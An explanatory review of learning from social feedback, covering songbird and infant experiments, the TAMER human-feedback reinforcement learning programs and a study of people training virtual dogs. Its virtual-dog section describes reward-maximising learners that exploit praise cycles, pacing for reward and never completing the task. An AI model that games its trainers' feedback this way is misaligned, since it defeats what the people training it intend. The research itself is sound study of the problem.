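To rule that out, an experimenter has to control when each reaction comes. Carouso-Peck and Goldstein (2019) did this with nine pairs of zebra finch brothers in *Female Social Feedback Reveals Non-imitative Mechanisms of Vocal Learning in Zebra Finches*. A young male zebra finch normally copies his father's song. The brothers stayed with their parents for 35 days, until about the age when males start to practise, and then moved into separate soundproof containers. When the brother in the *contingent* condition sang, Carouso-Peck triggered a video of a female fluffing up her feathers, which is a sign of arousal. The other brother, the *yoked control*, saw the same video at the same moment, whatever he was doing.

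Both brothers therefore saw the same number of fluff-ups with the same gaps between them, but only the contingent brother could learn from when the video appeared. The contingent birds developed more accurate versions of their fathers' songs. If the sight of a female merely kept a bird alert, both brothers would have benefited, so the gain came from the timing of the reactions relative to the bird's own singing rather than their number. The clicker depends on timing in the same way. Nine pairs are enough to show a consistent difference but too few to measure its size precisely.

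It is less clear what the birds could learn from the video's timing, because two reports describe it differently. Technology Networks' *Psychologists solve mystery of songbird learning* says the video played each time the bird's song matched his father's. Wilke, in *Image of the Day*, reports that the feedback did not reflect the quality of the song. If the video followed only good attempts, it was a scalar rating, and a bird could work out which attempts to repeat. If it followed any song, a bird could learn only that singing gets a reaction, and he must have improved in some other way, perhaps by practising harder. In both versions a person triggered the video, so the experiment shows that young finches can use a well-timed reaction, but not that live females provide one.

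Bistere, Gomez-Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches*, found that young males copied their tutor's song more accurately when a live adult female was present, and most accurately when her calls coincided with their practice. They also recorded from nerve cells in HVC, a brain region that controls song. Some cells responded to female calls while the bird was listening, in both juveniles and adults, but only juveniles' cells responded while the bird was singing. Calls can therefore reach the song system during practice at the age when the song is still changing.

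*Underestimated female tutors* (2024), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, claims that female feedback "directly promotes the accuracy of the learned song". This goes further than the evidence, because females may simply call more to males that practise well. Bat research has the same problem. *Maternal behavior influences vocal practice and learning processes* (2025) links the behaviour of greater sac-winged bat mothers to how much their pups babble, but the pups start about 80% of the interactions, so pups that babble more may just get more attention.

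### Ten minutes of well-timed smiles

Michael Goldstein had earlier studied the same question in humans with King and West. Their 2003 experiment involved 30 eight-month-old infants and their mothers, in two groups of 15 pairs. The broadcaster KSL reported that each pair came for two half-hour sessions, the first only to get used to the playroom. The second began with ten minutes of ordinary play. For the next ten minutes, the mothers took instructions through headphones, according to Science News' *Babble Rousers*. The researchers used the last ten minutes to see whether any change persisted.

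In the middle period, mothers in the contingent group smiled, moved closer and touched the baby just after it made a sound. The yoked mothers did the same things just as often, but on a schedule taken from the contingent group. Infants in the contingent group made more sounds, and more advanced ones, a result Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017) call "significant and striking" in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* Goldstein, King and West measured how speech-like the babbling was, for example whether it contained clear vowels and quick syllables such as "ba". The improvement lasted into the final ten minutes.

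Sturdy and Nicoladis think this is ordinary conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent when something pleasant follows it. That fits the increase in babbling, but it doesn't easily explain why the babbling got better. The mothers responded to sounds in general, so a grunt got the same smile as a "ba". Similarly, a rater in the corridor who approved every turn would not teach the learner which turns to take.

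Perhaps the infants could already make the better sounds and used them when somebody was answering. Infants babble mostly alone, but their most speech-like syllables are more common in exchanges with adults. The smiles may therefore have brought out an existing skill, which is different from a cowbird finding out which of his songs a female prefers. In Science News, the psychologist Michael Owren doubted that infants and songbirds share a mechanism.

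The yoked control has its own weakness when the outcome is an amount of behaviour, because the contingent group can score higher without any learning. Suppose that smiles teach nothing but excite some babies. An excitable baby makes one extra sound per smile and a placid baby makes none. In the contingent group, extra sounds earn extra smiles, so say the excitable baby gets 20 smiles and the placid baby gets 10. They make 20 and 0 extra sounds, an average of 10. The yoked group gets the same smiles, but half of the 20-smile schedules go to placid babies. Both kinds of baby therefore get 15 smiles on average, and only the excitable half react, so the group averages 7.5 extra sounds. The contingent group makes a third more extra sounds than the yoked group.

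The follow-up is better evidence of learning because excitement can't explain a change that depends on what the mother says. Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, asked mothers of 9.5-month-olds to speak to their infants, some using vowels and others using words built from consonants and vowels. The infants' babbling took on the sound pattern of their mother's speech only when she spoke in response to their babbling. The mothers' replies were examples to learn from as well as signs of approval, so this experiment tests a richer kind of feedback than a smile.

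### What infants expect from a listener

If infants learn that their sounds have effects, they should notice when the effects stop. Steven Elmlinger, Goldstein and colleagues had an experimenter play with infants for one minute and then keep a blank face for two. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* reports that two-month-olds did not change their babbling, while five-month-olds babbled in a burst and then stopped. Goldstein compares the burst to pressing the button again when a lift doesn't come. The experimenter was a stranger, so by five months the infants had generalised this expectation beyond their caregivers.

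Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, tried to create such an expectation without a human partner. They sat 30 infants aged five to six months in front of a toy monkey that moved its head and repeated whatever sound the infant made. The infants made sounds more and more often over about three minutes. When the experimenter switched the monkey off, the infants seemed to babble in a burst, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

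This is weaker evidence than the yoked studies. Diprossimo and colleagues had no group for which the monkey spoke at random, so some of the increase in babbling might have come from infants getting used to the room. They also excluded 25 other infants, nearly all for becoming upset, and the calm ones who remained may not be typical. Nor does the increase show that infants understand they are causing the replies. Diprossimo and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial agent in earlier simulations showed the same kind of increase in movement without any model of cause and effect.

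An older experiment included the missing control, but it studied head movements. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes how the psychologist Watson hung a toy over the cribs of two-month-olds so that their head movements made it move. The infants moved their heads more and smiled and cooed at the toy. Yoked infants, whose toy moved regardless of what they did, showed neither change. Infants can evidently learn from a well-timed consequence that involves no approval.

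### Approval against a consequence from the world

None of these experiments shows that approval is more efficient than environmental reward. The yoked learners got feedback they could not use, so the contingent learners only outperformed learners with an uninformative signal. The babbling study shows a change after ten minutes of a mother's attention, but nobody knows whether a light that came on after each sound would have produced that change faster or more slowly.

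A direct comparison would need two groups of infants with the same target, such as a set share of clear syllables. After a qualifying sound, one group would get a smile and the other a non-social consequence, such as a moving toy, with the same delay. Each group would need its own yoked control, because smiles and toys may excite infants to different degrees. The experimenters would have to continue until the infants reached the target, and count the sounds, the responses and the adults' time. Software would have to decide which sounds qualified for the toy, because if a person decided, the toy would only be a way of delivering a human label.

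The closest songbird parallel to learning from environmental reward is a method for changing adult song. A computer plays a short burst of white noise whenever the bird sings a chosen version of a syllable, and the bird learns to avoid that version. *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong* (2025) notes that company may be irrelevant to this kind of learning or even get in the way. A bird can therefore adjust its song without a listener's approval. But the speed of this learning is hard to compare with a juvenile's, because the adult is altering a finished song while the juvenile is building one.

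Approval often takes little extra time to give. Diprossimo and colleagues estimate that caregivers answer about 30–50% of infant sounds in natural interactions, and most of those caregivers would have been with the infant anyway. Infants don't seem to need any particular style of response. Sturdy and Nicoladis point out that parents in some cultures do not address children directly until the children start to speak, yet all typically developing children learn to talk. Those children may still get smiles and touches, so this is evidence against the need for spoken replies but not against the need for social feedback in general.

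### Learning one listener's taste

A learner that follows a listener's reactions acquires whatever that listener responds to. The North Carolina males developed a different song from their local one because their only female listeners were Texan. The females made no error, since the song suited Texan females, but it would have prepared the males poorly for courting in North Carolina.

The standard by which females judge songs can also change. Animals seldom teach each other by reward and punishment, and a female cowbird need not intend to teach anything, yet her reactions seem to influence other females as well as males. In large aviaries, where the birds lived in flocks, females changed their song preferences, apparently by watching which songs drew wing strokes from other females. West told Sridhar that she and King had once thought these preferences were innate, because they didn't change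 in the chambers. West's one caveat about the 1988 work is that the chambers forced males and females together. A male in a flock can choose his company, so he has some choice about whose approval shapes his song.

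## Tetris taught by button presses: the TAMER experiments

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches a computer program play a game and presses one key after a good move and another after a bad one. The program learns to predict these key presses, then makes the move it predicts the person will rate highest. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the method with Tetris in *TAMER*. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added a faster game and a way to allow for the person's slow reactions.

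### Predicting the trainer's key presses

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time onto a board ten squares wide and twenty high. A complete row disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top, so the usual score is the number of rows, or "lines", cleared. Human players steer each piece as it falls, but Knox and Stone's program, like other Tetris-learning programs, picked a final resting place from a list. The trainer judged that placement while the next piece was falling, pressing "p" for positive feedback or "n" for negative. Repeated presses made the feedback stronger.

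Before each move, the program works out what the board would look like after every possible placement. It describes the board with 22 numbers, called *features*, which include the height of each column, the difference in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). It then predicts the trainer's feedback from how much each feature would change:

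predicted feedback = w₁·Δf₁ + w₂·Δf₂ + … + w₂₂·Δf₂₂

Here Δf is the change in a feature and w is a weight that the program has to learn. If the trainer presses a key after the move, the program compares the feedback with its prediction and corrects every weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feedback − prediction) × Δf

where α is a small number that sets the size of the correction.

Suppose all the weights are zero and the program places a piece so that it creates two holes. The program predicted 0, and the trainer presses "n" once, which counts as −1. With α = 0.01, the weight for holes falls to −0.02. The program now predicts a slightly negative rating for any placement that makes a hole, anywhere on the board and with any piece, so a single label can change how it plays on boards it has never encountered.

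If the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves its weights unchanged, because she may have stopped paying attention. The program doesn't explore by making random moves. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad placement, the predicted rating for that placement falls until another placement has the highest rating, and the program tries that one next.

Knox and Stone also described how to turn Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into TAMER. Sarsa estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. To convert it, a programmer replaces the environmental reward with the trainer's key presses and sets the discount factor γ to zero, so that the estimates reflect only approval of the present move. The programmer also makes the program always choose the action with the highest estimate and skip the update when the trainer presses no key.

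The program can ignore later feedback because the trainer is supposed to have looked ahead already. She presses "n" when a piece leaves a hole because the hole will block a row for many moves, so the program never has to trace a lost game back to a piece it misplaced a hundred moves earlier. It also doesn't add up her feedback over time. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) found that doing so can go wrong because people's feedback tends to be positive.

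The drawback is that the program depends entirely on the trainer's foresight. It never receives the score, so if she mistakenly approves of tall towers, nothing corrects the mistake.

### When the trainer reacts late

Tetris is slow enough for a person to judge each placement. In Knox and Stone's second game, Mountain Car, a car must roll back and forth between two slopes to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. About every 150 milliseconds, the program chooses whether to accelerate left, right or not at all. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 200 milliseconds, so the program has always chosen its next action before a key press arrives.

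TAMER therefore divides each key press among the recent steps, in proportion to the chance that the trainer was reacting to each one:

credit for a step = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from the step's end to its start

where x is the time before the key press and f is an assumed distribution of reaction times. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone spread f evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The step before it covers a quarter of the possible reaction times and gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program then corrects its weights as if the trainer had judged a blend of the three.

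Some of the credit always goes to the wrong action, but only to an action within about half a second of the right one. A trainer who regularly takes longer than 0.6 seconds to respond would mislabel nearly every action.

### A fast start and a low ceiling in Tetris

Nine people, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science, trained Tetris programs. By the third game, their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score.

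| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER did better after three games than the relational learner did after 120. But the genetic algorithm eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER.

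Games are a poor unit for this comparison, because a good player's games last longer. A cleared line removes ten squares and each piece adds four, so a line takes two and a half pieces. A game of 66 lines is about 165 placements, plus at most 50 for the blocks still on the board at the end. A game of 586,103 lines is about 1.5 million placements, and a trainer watching one placement per second would need 17 days to watch it. The most successful methods therefore use far more environment steps than it appears from the table, and it is hard to see how a person could supervise play at that level.

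The count of three games leaves out the trainers' practice. Each trainer did two practice runs, which Knox and Stone's instructions put at about ten minutes, before a real session of about fifteen. The instructions also gave advice on strategy, such as rewarding a long-awaited move heavily, and the best trainer won a choice of Russian vodka or a good dinner. A trainer needs to practise only once, however many programs they train, but practice is a large part of the training time for somebody who trains just one.

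The features also contain a good deal of human knowledge, since a program that counts holes doesn't have to discover that holes matter. Knox and Stone took the features from earlier work on policy iteration, and several other researchers had used a similar set, so they can't account for TAMER's early lead over those methods. Still, learning Tetris from a picture of the board would surely have taken more than three games.

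Two of the rival algorithms also learned faster than the table suggests. An earlier version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its developers rejected it because it had got worse by the fifth and never recovered. The table lists policy iteration as reaching its peak after 1,500 games, but Knox and Stone write in the same paper that it clears several thousand lines after about 50 games. It started ahead because its designers set its first weights by hand, and these already cleared about 30 lines.

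Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the program any better. Its policy was then fixed, and later scores varied only with the luck of the pieces. One program cleared 809 lines in a single game. The low peak is therefore partly a result of when the nine trainers stopped. Li, Hung and colleagues later studied whether a program could get more and better feedback from its trainers through behaviour unrelated to the task, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*.

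But the trainers may have been right to stop. In 2008 Knox and Stone blamed the learning rule, which made small corrections of a fixed size, because this approach had repeatedly failed on Tetris in other programs. They also suspected that a weighted sum of these features was good enough to choose placements but not to predict what a person would approve of. The features themselves were probably not the obstacle, since some of the high-scoring programs used the same kind of weighted sum.

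### Mountain Car and the difference between trainers

Mountain Car allowed a closer comparison, because Knox and Stone ran the rival algorithm themselves and gave it the same features. Nineteen people first drove the car until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the goal. Each then trained three programs for 20 episodes apiece, the first as practice. The environmental reward was −1 for every step, so a program's score depended only on how many steps it took to reach the goal. The trainers knew this, but their programs never received the score.

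Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa. They tuned "Sarsa-3" for the best total score over its first three episodes and "Sarsa-20" for the best total over twenty. On average, the TAMER programs beat Sarsa-3 throughout and Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which they were about level with Sarsa-20. Over all twenty episodes, TAMER used fewer environment steps than either version of Sarsa.

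The result depended on the trainer. Programs taught by the best five trainers stayed ahead of both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Part of this gap is luck, because Knox and Stone chose the best and worst trainers using the same runs they then plotted. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, so programming knowledge didn't seem to matter.

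The totals in this comparison leave out the trainers' practice for TAMER and the tuning for Sarsa, which took Knox and Stone at least fifty rounds of changing one setting, testing it and keeping the best value. Their instructions also warned trainers against deciding that a program was "good enough" when it could still improve a lot.

### Rich but flawed, poor but flawless

Both games show the same pattern, in which human feedback gives a fast start and environmental reward eventually catches up or goes much further. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explain it by the content of the two signals. They call human feedback "informationally rich yet flawed". Each key press separates good behaviour from bad with the long run in view, but people make mistakes, accept low standards and get bored. The environmental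 reward is "poor yet flawless". A chess program gets nothing until the game ends, but a policy that earns the highest return is the best one by definition. (The definition assumes, of course, that the designer chose the right score.)

If that is correct, a learner should use human feedback early and environmental reward later. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of doing this in Mountain Car. They took the finished feedback models of two trainers, a typical one and the best of the nineteen, and gave each model to Sarsa. Sarsa learned from environmental reward for 500 episodes with no further human input. In the table, H is the model's prediction of the trainer's feedback, and Q is Sarsa's estimate of the return.

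| How H enters the learning | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Add H to the environmental reward, with a fading weight | Reliably better than Sarsa alone |
| 2. Give H to Sarsa as one more feature | Worse than Sarsa alone |
| 3. Train Q to match H before learning starts | Small and inconsistent gain |
| 4. Add a fixed multiple of H to Q at all times | Better than Sarsa alone, but only if Q starts low |
| 5. Add "whatever TAMER would do" as an extra action | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
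| 6. Add H to Q only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best overall |
| 7. Let TAMER choose the action, with a fading probability | Second-best total score |
| 8. Give extra reward for reaching states where the highest H is larger | Little effect |

The three most reliable methods (1, 6 and 7) all reduce the trainer's influence by 2% after each episode, so it halves about every 34 episodes and is almost zero by the 500th. The trainer therefore has the most influence at the start, when Sarsa has learned nothing, and her mistakes eventually stop mattering.

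Method 6 also has the advantage that H never enters Sarsa's estimates. If the trainer prefers a bad action, the program tries it more often, but it still records the bad result that follows. Method 7 keeps the estimates separate too, but at every step it either follows the TAMER policy completely or ignores it. Knox and Stone think method 6 earned a better total because H influences the choice of action more gently.

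Methods 2, 3 and 5 alter Sarsa's model before learning starts, and they were among the worst four. One possible reason is that Knox and Stone had tuned Sarsa's settings for the original model. Another problem with Method 2 is that H is a single feature that applies everywhere, so correcting its weight after one step shifts the estimates for every state and action.

The failure of method 8 is more informative. Its extra reward is modeled on the change in a fixed "potential" assigned to each state. Reinforcement learning researchers consider rewards of that kind safe because they leave the best policies unchanged, a guarantee restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026). But a potential can only rank states, and the trainers' feedback apparently mainly indicated which action was better in a given state. Knox and Stone add that trainers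 may have adapted their feedback to TAMER, which doesn't use rankings of states.

Sarsa's starting estimates also mattered. Alone, Sarsa did best when every estimate started at 0. That is too optimistic in this game because the program loses a point at every step, so the estimate for any action falls once the program has tried it. This leads a lone learner to try everything. But if H steers the program to a good action, the estimate for that action falls while the untried bad actions stay at 0 and look better. When Knox and Stone started the estimates at about −120, roughly the worst score of a good policy, trying good actions raised their estimates, and nearly every method improved.

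With the typical trainer's model, several methods beat both Sarsa and TAMER in total score and in the last 100 episodes. With the best trainer's model, only methods 6 and 7 beat TAMER in total score. Knox and Stone then let Sarsa train alone for 1,000 episodes instead of 500, and it still performed worse than almost all the successful combinations. One session of key presses had therefore improved final performance as well as early performance.

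The evidence comes from one simple game and two trainers' models. For methods with an adjustable strength, Knox and Stone reported the best of four to six values. Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, strengthens the case somewhat with two combination techniques that consistently did better than either kind of feedback alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone let the trainer give feedback at any time while the program was also learning from environmental reward.

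### From Deep TAMER to 2026

The original TAMER used a weighted sum of hand-built features because a weighted sum of raw pixels describes a game poorly. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained it to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. The network took in the two latest images, a total of 51,200 pixel values, and chose among four actions about twenty times a second.

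A network of this size normally needs far more labels than one person can give in a quarter of an hour. Warnell and colleagues reduced the need in two ways. Before the trainer arrived, they trained the first part of the network to compress images from random play into 100 numbers, which required no labels. During training, the program stored every key press and learned from it repeatedly, updating from the stored presses every ten steps even though a new press came only about every 25 steps. The program assumed that each press referred to something between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, so it spread the credit for each press over about 76 steps.

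Nine trainers practised for ten minutes and then spent fifteen training a program to play a bowling game, using about 1,000 key presses each. The programs' average score passed the trainers' own average after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. Six of the nine trainers produced a program that outplayed them. Each trainer had played only two games, however, so outscoring them is a weak test. Seeing that a ball has missed the pins is also easier than timing the throw.

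Fifteen minutes at twenty steps a second is 18,000 environment steps, not counting the trainers' practice or the random play used for the compression. Two leading reinforcement learning algorithms of the time had failed to learn a good policy for Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps. The original TAMER also failed when five people trained it on the same images, so the labels alone were not enough.

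The advantage in Bowling disappeared in the version of the game used in *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). In that version, the program makes one decision per ball, choosing where to start and when and how to steer, and its reward is the number of pins knocked down. All the methods tested scored about the same, with or without a trainer, probably because the result follows each decision immediately and leaves almost no credit assignment for a person to do.

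Their other two games were harder because the program had to find a treasure in a maze or catch a fleeing opponent while seeing only the areas it had explored. Fifty people without training rated the program for ten minutes by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale, and it added these ratings to the environmental reward. A model fitted to the ratings then replaced the trainers for another ten minutes. With the fifteen trainers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the programs succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than the same algorithm without ratings, and matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. They also succeeded up to 50 points more often than an updated Deep TAMER. However, Deep TAMER learned from ratings alone, so some of that gap may come from the environmental reward rather than from better use of the ratings.

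Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that in those ratings the same trainer often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times, probably because trainers expect more as the program improves. They assumed that a trainer's standard stays steady for five seconds, which covers ten ratings, and turned each five-second stretch into 45 preference comparisons, treating small differences as ties. This required no extra human time. Learning from these comparisons gave better results than predicting the ratings directly when they used the fifteen highest-scoring trainers, but slightly worse results in the treasure game when they used all fifty, because some trainers' ratings were too unreliable.

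Ji and Chen then combined the fifty trainers' reward models by vote on each comparison. Programs that learned from the votes did best in all three games, and in both maze games they beat programs trained on a detailed reward designed by experts. Each program now depended on more than eight hours of human rating instead of ten minutes, though the same votes can train any number of programs.

Most research on training robots with human feedback is still at an early stage. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people's feedback trained robots that work near humans. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Some researchers want to replace button presses. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses fNIRS, which measures brain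 activity with near-infrared light.

Coroiu and colleagues also ran their own virtual-reality experiment, in which a robot moved around near participants. Some participants gave feedback whenever they chose, as TAMER's trainers did, and others gave it when the system prompted them. Volunteered feedback more closely matched participants' later reports of how safe they had felt than prompted feedback did.

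## People training virtual dogs: praise as a message or as a reward

The TAMER program picks the move it expects the trainer to like best and ignores any approval that might come later. Most reinforcement learning programs would add up the later approval too, as they do with points in a game. Which approach is right depends on what people mean by their praise. To investigate this, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked more than 700 people to train virtual dogs or a virtual child (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019).

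Suppose parents give a two-year-old some candy for using the toilet. The child might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents gave him candy. Either way he uses the toilet again, so we can't tell from his behaviour which conclusion he drew. The two conclusions lead to different behaviour only in tasks with several steps.

### Two ways to learn from a biscuit

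A *reward-maximising* learner treats a person's feedback like food it has found for itself. It values an action *a* in state *s* at

Q(s, a) = f₀ + the highest achievable value of (γ·f₁ + γ²·f₂ + …)

where f₀ is the feedback for the action itself and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for the steps after it. This is the usual return, with the trainer's feedback in place of environmental reward.

An *action-signalling* learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π\* in mind and tries to work out which one it is. It starts with a probability for every possible policy and updates these by Bayes' rule:

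P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

Each factor after P(π\*) is the probability that a teacher with target policy π\* would have given that feedback. Ho and colleagues' program scaled feedback to a value f from −1 to 1. The factor was 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was the one π\* prescribes, and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was not.

Suppose a dog can go only up or right, and both are equally likely to be correct. It goes up and hears "Good dog!", which counts as 0.5. The factor is 0.73 for policies that choose "up" and 0.27 for the others, so the probability that "up" is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Praise for a second step up raises it to 0.88. Silence counts as 0 and changes nothing, because it makes both factors 0.5. More praise makes the learner more confident that the step is right, but gives it no reason to go back and repeat the step.

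### How a dog can earn more by never going home

In Ho and colleagues' task, the dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and its house is at the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The teacher can give a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (+0.5) or a few treats (+1).

Suppose the owner praises each of the first three steps, gives treats when the dog enters the house, and does nothing when it walks back along the path. A dog that goes straight home collects 2.5, and the day ends. But when it is one tile from the house, it can also step back for nothing, step forward for another 0.5, and repeat. With γ = 0.9, pacing forever is worth

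0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9²) = 2.37

which is more than twice the value of the treats. A reward-maximising dog therefore learns to stay on the path and never goes in.

This is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of steps that returns the learner to where it started and earns a net reward:

f₀ + γ·f₁ + γ²·f₂ + … + γⁿ·fₙ > 0.

A cycle with a small positive total may be harmless, because it misleads the learner only if it also yields more reward than finishing the task. Ho and colleagues include this stricter condition in their formal definition. They prove that fixed feedback containing such a cycle can't teach the target behaviour to a learner that fully maximises reward. In the example, pacing yields more reward than going in when γ is above about 0.78.

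The owner could stop the pacing by scolding every backward step. But the dog could then walk a six-step loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left onto the path. An owner who praises correct moves, including leaving the garden, and scolds wrong ones gives four praises and two scoldings per lap, for a net reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, endless laps are worth about 2.6 to a dog standing next to the house, so it still doesn't enter the house.

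Harsher punishment in the garden would remove the loop, and so would rewarding only the arrival at the house. Clicker trainers instead stop rewarding quarter turns once a dog makes them reliably, so the dog can't keep earning rewards for the early steps.

### Feedback for single steps and for an improving dog

In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take a single step and gave feedback with a slider. Whether a loop gives a positive total reward depends on how many praises make up for a scolding, so Ho and colleagues asked the participants what a dog would prefer. Thirty-five thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. By the participants' own answers, 36 of them had created at least one positive reward cycle. On average, the six-step loop yielded a reward of 1.20.

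The participants fell into two main groups. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the message hypothesis predicts. Sixteen praised the dog for being on the path whichever way it was walking, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Pacing then brings the dog even more reward, because it is praised in both directions. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they hadn't just misunderstood the goal. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), a first report of this experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one person whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising dog.

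Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people because a shock or a biscuit might seem like a reward and "Good dog!" like a message. Half could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and half could give only words. The results were almost the same, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group producing cycles.

People might also praise generously at first and cut back once the dog has learned. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight "days". The dog's moves were fixed in advance, regardless of feedback, though the participants believed they were teaching it well. The dog improved, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and then walked the six-step loop. Participants' feedback for the loop still totaled 0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

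In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before the loop. The average reward for the loop was then only 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. Correct steps still received about 0.4 each, slightly less than the value of one praise. These teachers were therefore moving towards feedback that a reward-maximiser could learn from, but slowly, and only after the dog already knew the task.

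### When the learner exploits the praise

The strongest test is whether people change their feedback when a learner takes advantage of it. In three further experiments, 540 people trained programs that actually learned from them. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each, so each person gave at most 100 labels. Two of the six programs were action-signalling, and four were reward-maximising. The dogs made some random moves in the first experiment and none in the second. The third experiment replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

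All the programs learned to stay on the path about equally well, except in the second experiment, where reward-maximisers that started with no expectation of reward did better than those that started expecting a lot. People could teach the action-signalling programs to finish the task, but had much less success with the reward-maximising ones, which often kept collecting praise along the way.

Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong moves. These taught all six programs within the ten days, so the time limit was not the obstacle. The human teachers gave a similar number of labels, but the reward-maximisers misinterpreted them.

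People did not reduce their praise for the early steps when the learner exploited it. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more of this praise to reward-maximisers that could plan ahead, which were better at finding loops that gained them reward. These planners were also harder to train than reward-maximisers that learned by trial and error. Programs that were better at maximising human reward were generally worse at learning what the human wanted.

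Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise as a message, but the teachers may not have worked out why the dog was pacing. Ten short days gave them little chance to diagnose a reward cycle, and most were probably not experienced trainers. The experiments are better evidence of what people do than of what they intend, though someone designing a learner faces the same feedback either way.

The virtual dogs also had no wishes of their own. A real dog might get tired or want to go indoors, which could break a cycle, so owners with the same habits may have less trouble with real dogs.

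### Praise that outlasts the person who gives it

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues had already argued in *Social is special* (2017) that treating praise as ordinary reward had disappointed researchers in child psychology, animal behaviour and robotics.

In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to use conditioning principles found in animals to explain how children learn social behaviour. These principles did not easily explain why children often keep doing what adults have praised even after the praise stops. By those principles, a girl who shares her toys only to please her father should gradually stop once he is no longer there to reward her. But in a 1978 study, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to donate money they had won, and they still behaved accordingly two weeks later.

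Ho and MacGlashan's explanation is that a child can take praise as information about an action's *value*, meaning the good results it will eventually bring. If so, the father's silence is not evidence against sharing, just as silence changes nothing for the action-signalling dog. The child may also adopt the father's liking for sharing and come to enjoy it for its own sake.

In one study, children who had received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months later than children who had only been offered it. They may have adopted the adults' view of the vegetable. But the rewards may also have led them to eat enough of it to acquire the taste, which would be learning from environmental reward.

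Work by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues cite in their 2019 paper, is better evidence that people interpret praise. People took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when they believed that the teacher didn't know their ability, but did the reverse when they believed that the teacher knew it. Praise for an easy task can suggest that the teacher expected little. A theory in which praise is simply pleasant doesn't explain the reversal.

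Reward was disappointing as a complete explanation, but rewarding children can still work. Ho and MacGlashan cite a review of 41 studies which concluded that praise and reprimands make children more likely to follow instructions.

### Why animals seldom teach this way

Biologists have found few clear cases of animals rewarding or punishing one another to enforce cooperation or train their young, though they expected this to be common. Adult meerkats give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but this gives the pups a chance to learn, not feedback on what they did. Macaque mothers pucker their lips at infants, apparently to encourage them to walk. However, infants that received puckers walked significantly more than other infants in only one of the 12 weeks of observation.

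Ho and colleagues suggested in 2017 that most animals can't infer what a teacher has in mind. An animal without that ability learns little from each reward, so teaching it a sequence takes many rewards and careful planning, and evolution seldom favours the effort.

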